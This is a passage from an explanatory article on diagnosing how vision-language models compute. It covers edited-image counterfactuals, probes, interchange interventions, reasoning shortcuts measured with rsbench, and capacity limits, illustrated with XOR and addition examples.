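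VLMs can fail this test badly. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changed a familiar count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. The three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL answered 138 of the unedited images correctly but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 images, it gave the same answer after the edit. Testing it only on the unedited images would have suggested that it could usually count correctly.

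Zhou and colleagues also blurred images in seven steps until no outlines remained, which should remove the information needed to answer. On RePOPE, a benchmark about which objects are present in an image, about half the answers stayed the same throughout, and more than 90% of those were correct. This may be weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because a model that correctly answers "no" for the sharp image, and answers "no" whenever it can't see anything, would produce the same result.

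### Why a probe is not enough

Unlike these tests, a probe examines the model's internal representations, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present. In the model that computes the XOR of the first three digits, the image encoder may still represent the fourth and fifth perfectly. A probe would then read all five, although the last two never affect the answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) make this point formally in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using a network they built so that a probe finds information the network doesn't use.

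The edited animals show the same gap in real models. When Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar count instead of the correct one, probes had favoured the correct count at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for the three-billion-parameter version and 62.5% for the seven-billion-parameter version. Testing whether information affects the answer requires changing that information and observing the result. Pang and colleagues did this by hiding the vectors of individual stones, though a more informative version of the test exists.

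### Swapping internal values

An interchange intervention runs a model on two inputs, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and lets the receiving run continue. The experimenter first proposes an algorithm and predicts how the same swap would change its output. In the example by Geiger, Lu and colleagues, a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm computes x + y before adding z. For the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the sums are 6 and 15. If some vector holds x + y, copying it from the second run into the first should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the answer stays at 6, the later steps don't use that vector, and if it becomes 15, the vector already holds the whole sum.

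XOR has only two possible answers, so the inputs must be chosen more carefully. For example, "10110" and "11100" both have an XOR of 1, but after three digits the running result is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Copying the second running result into the first run should give 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0. This prediction is useful because the output would be 1 if the model ignored the swap or if the swap copied the finished answer.

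Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turn this into a score, the interchange intervention accuracy:

(swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer) / (all swaps tested)

They illustrate it with a tiny network that computes the AND of two inputs. Its two internal values are

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

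and it answers True if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It is right on all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores x₁ in h₁ and x₂ in h₂. If we copy h₁ from the input (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1), x₁ is 1 in both, so the answer should still be True. But h₁ drops from 0.5 to 0.45, the total is exactly 1, and the network answers False. Six of the 32 possible swaps go wrong in this way, so the score is 81.25% even though every ordinary answer is correct.

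In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, for example, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the one to the left or right of a given square. In one pair of runs, the correct answer was red (the first square) for the first image and black (the third square) for the second. They copied the vector of the prompt's last token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

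On average over 100 such pairs, copying at layers 0 to 19 left the answer unchanged. At layers 20 to 22, the model gave the colour of the third square in the first image, which was blue in this example. From layer 23 onwards, it answered black. So the model first identifies the position the question refers to and then looks up the colour there. The blue answer is the main evidence for this, because it is wrong for both original questions and only makes sense if the copied vector holds a position.

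Cui and colleagues found the same pattern in five VLMs from three families. They tested only scenes with three objects and questions the models answered correctly. Running the same swaps with five and seven squares would test whether the mechanism extends to larger scenes. Cui and colleagues also found that background tokens carry information about object positions, so changing only the tokens that cover an object may miss some of the position information the model uses.

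Zhou and colleagues followed up their probes with swaps. They copied the last token's vector from the run on an edited image into the run on the original and measured how far the model's output shifted towards the edited count. The shift was small through the middle layers, then more than tripled at layer 27 of 36, from 0.067 to 0.223 on the scale of the model's raw scores. Almost all of the increase came from that layer's attention step. The small shift in the middle layers doesn't prove that the count goes unused there, because after an early swap, later layers can still get information about the original image from the visual tokens and overwrite the copied vector.

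A model may have learned the intended function even if its internal computation doesn't match a particular algorithm for that function. As Liu and colleagues showed, a transformer can compute XOR by combining digits in pairs or by counting the ones, and neither method produces a running result after the third digit. The experimenter therefore has to check for several algorithms at many places in the network.

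Often no single vector matches a variable exactly, so researchers learn an alignment map, a function that translates internal vectors into the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove under fairly weak assumptions that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched to any algorithm. In their experiments, randomly initialised language models reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on a language task they couldn't do, because the map in effect solved the task for them.

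Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result, but it may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between linear and more complex maps. A practical safeguard is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and trust only the difference between the two scores. Nobody appears to have run interchange interventions on a VLM fine-tuned on three-digit XOR, although this could be done with the released models.

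### Right answers from wrong concepts

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a network turns the image into concepts, such as digits, and a fixed rule turns the concepts into an answer. The rule can't be wrong, because the designers wrote it. But if training uses only the answers, the network can learn wrong concepts that still lead to right answers, which is called a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops whenever it should. But if a new rule lets the car pass red lights in an emergency, it could drive into pedestrians.

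The rsbench suite checks for such shortcuts before and after training. Before training, its countrss tool counts the ways of reading the concepts that would give the right answer on every training example. The correct reading is included in the count, so a count above 1 means shortcuts exist. Bortolotti and colleagues report 24 readings for three-digit XOR when the examples include all eight rows of the truth table, and 6 for the AND of three digits.

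We can reproduce these numbers by hand. A network could read the three positions in any of 6 orders, and could read each position correctly, with 0 and 1 swapped, always as 0 or always as 1, which gives 6 × 4³ = 384 possible readings. Any change of order preserves XOR, and so does swapping 0 and 1 in an even number of positions. There are four ways to swap the digits in none or two of the three positions, so 6 × 4 = 24 readings fit XOR. Only changes of order preserve AND. With a single training example, 192 readings fit XOR.

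These shortcuts needn't cause errors on larger scenes. A network that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 in the first two positions, but reads the other digits correctly, always gets the XOR of five digits right, so measuring accuracy by scene size would not reveal the problem. The number of possible shortcuts also depends on the architecture. If the network has to read every position in the same way, it can't swap 0 and 1 in only two of them. Swapping them in all three gives the wrong XOR, so only the correct reading fits the eight rows.

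After training, rsbench compares the concepts with their true values. One measure is a confusion matrix, which shows how often the network takes each concept for each other one. Another is collapse:

1 − (number of concept values the network uses) / (number of true values)

Bortolotti and colleagues trained a neuro-symbolic system called DeepProbLog to add two digits, using only pairs in which both were even or both were odd. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.94 for the sums but 0.06 for the digits themselves. Its collapse was 0.61 because it used only some of the ten digits. Marconato and colleagues note that collapse can't reveal whether a network has swapped 0 and 1, since the network still uses both values. The confusion matrix would show the swap.

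Both measures need images with labelled concepts. Without such images, one can train several networks on the same answers and check whether they agree on the concepts. If they disagree, the answers weren't enough to determine the concepts. Even if they agree, they may all have learned the same shortcut.

A VLM fine-tuned end to end doesn't output concepts, so the definition doesn't strictly apply to it. For such networks, rsbench estimates the concepts from internal vectors, which adds noise. Chen and colleagues avoided the issue in VLC by training the VLM on correct lists of objects instead of on the circuit's answers.

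### Failures that are not shortcuts

A model that fails on larger scenes doesn't match the intended function there, but it may still have learned the right procedure. It could fail because the procedure needs more layers than the model has, because it misidentifies objects, or because fine-tuning on small scenes trained it to stop writing too soon.

Limited capacity is the hardest of these to distinguish from a shortcut. A model that updates a running result correctly but runs out of layers after three digits gives the same answers as one that learned to combine exactly three, so single changes can't separate them. More computation might, because it should help only the first model. Ye and colleagues found that a recurrent VLM could handle longer shell games than any in its training, where fine-tuning without recurrence failed. This is consistent with limited capacity in the non-recurrent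 model, but recurrence may also have led the recurrent model to learn a different procedure.

Another control is to fine-tune the same model on larger scenes. If a model trained on five-digit addition solves new five-digit problems, a lack of capacity can't explain why the same model failed on them after training on three-digit addition. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues had this control for their towers, but Chen and colleagues did not. Addition suits this control better than XOR, because a model could memorise all 32 rows of the five-digit XOR table. Failure after training on larger scenes would be less conclusive, since some functions are hard for a network to learn even when it has the capacity to represent them.

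A habit of giving short answers can't explain the XOR results, because XOR answers are equally long at every size. For addition, one could test this explanation with five-digit numbers that have leading zeros, such as 00809 + 00489. The picture is as large as for any other five-digit problem, but the sum fits within four digits. One could also supply the first digits of the correct sum and check whether the model continues correctly. If it does, it can compute digits that it wouldn't have written unprompted.

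The table shows what each explanation predicts for tasks like addition and XOR, where every object affects the answer. These predictions assume that the model treats text and images alike, that the resampled scenes are no harder to read and their answers no harder to compute, and that the model fails for only one of these reasons, though in practice several may apply at once.

| Test | Uses a statistical feature | Exact rule for three objects only | Correct rule, too few layers | Correct rule, misreads objects | Correct rule, stops writing early |
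|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by scene size | imperfect even at three | near 100% at three, low from four | high up to a limit, then low | declines gradually | drops where answers get longer |
| Resampled three-object scenes | falls | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Larger scenes read correctly | low | low | low | high | low |
| Larger problems as text | low | low | low | high | low |
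| One change in a larger scene | answer changes only if the feature does | answer ignores some objects | answer ignores objects past the limit | answer usually changes, whichever object it is | the digits it writes change correctly |
| Swapping the running result | no match | match for three objects at most | match up to the limit | match | match |
| Fine-tuning on larger scenes | still falls on resampled scenes | high at the added sizes | stays low | rises only as far as reading improves | high |
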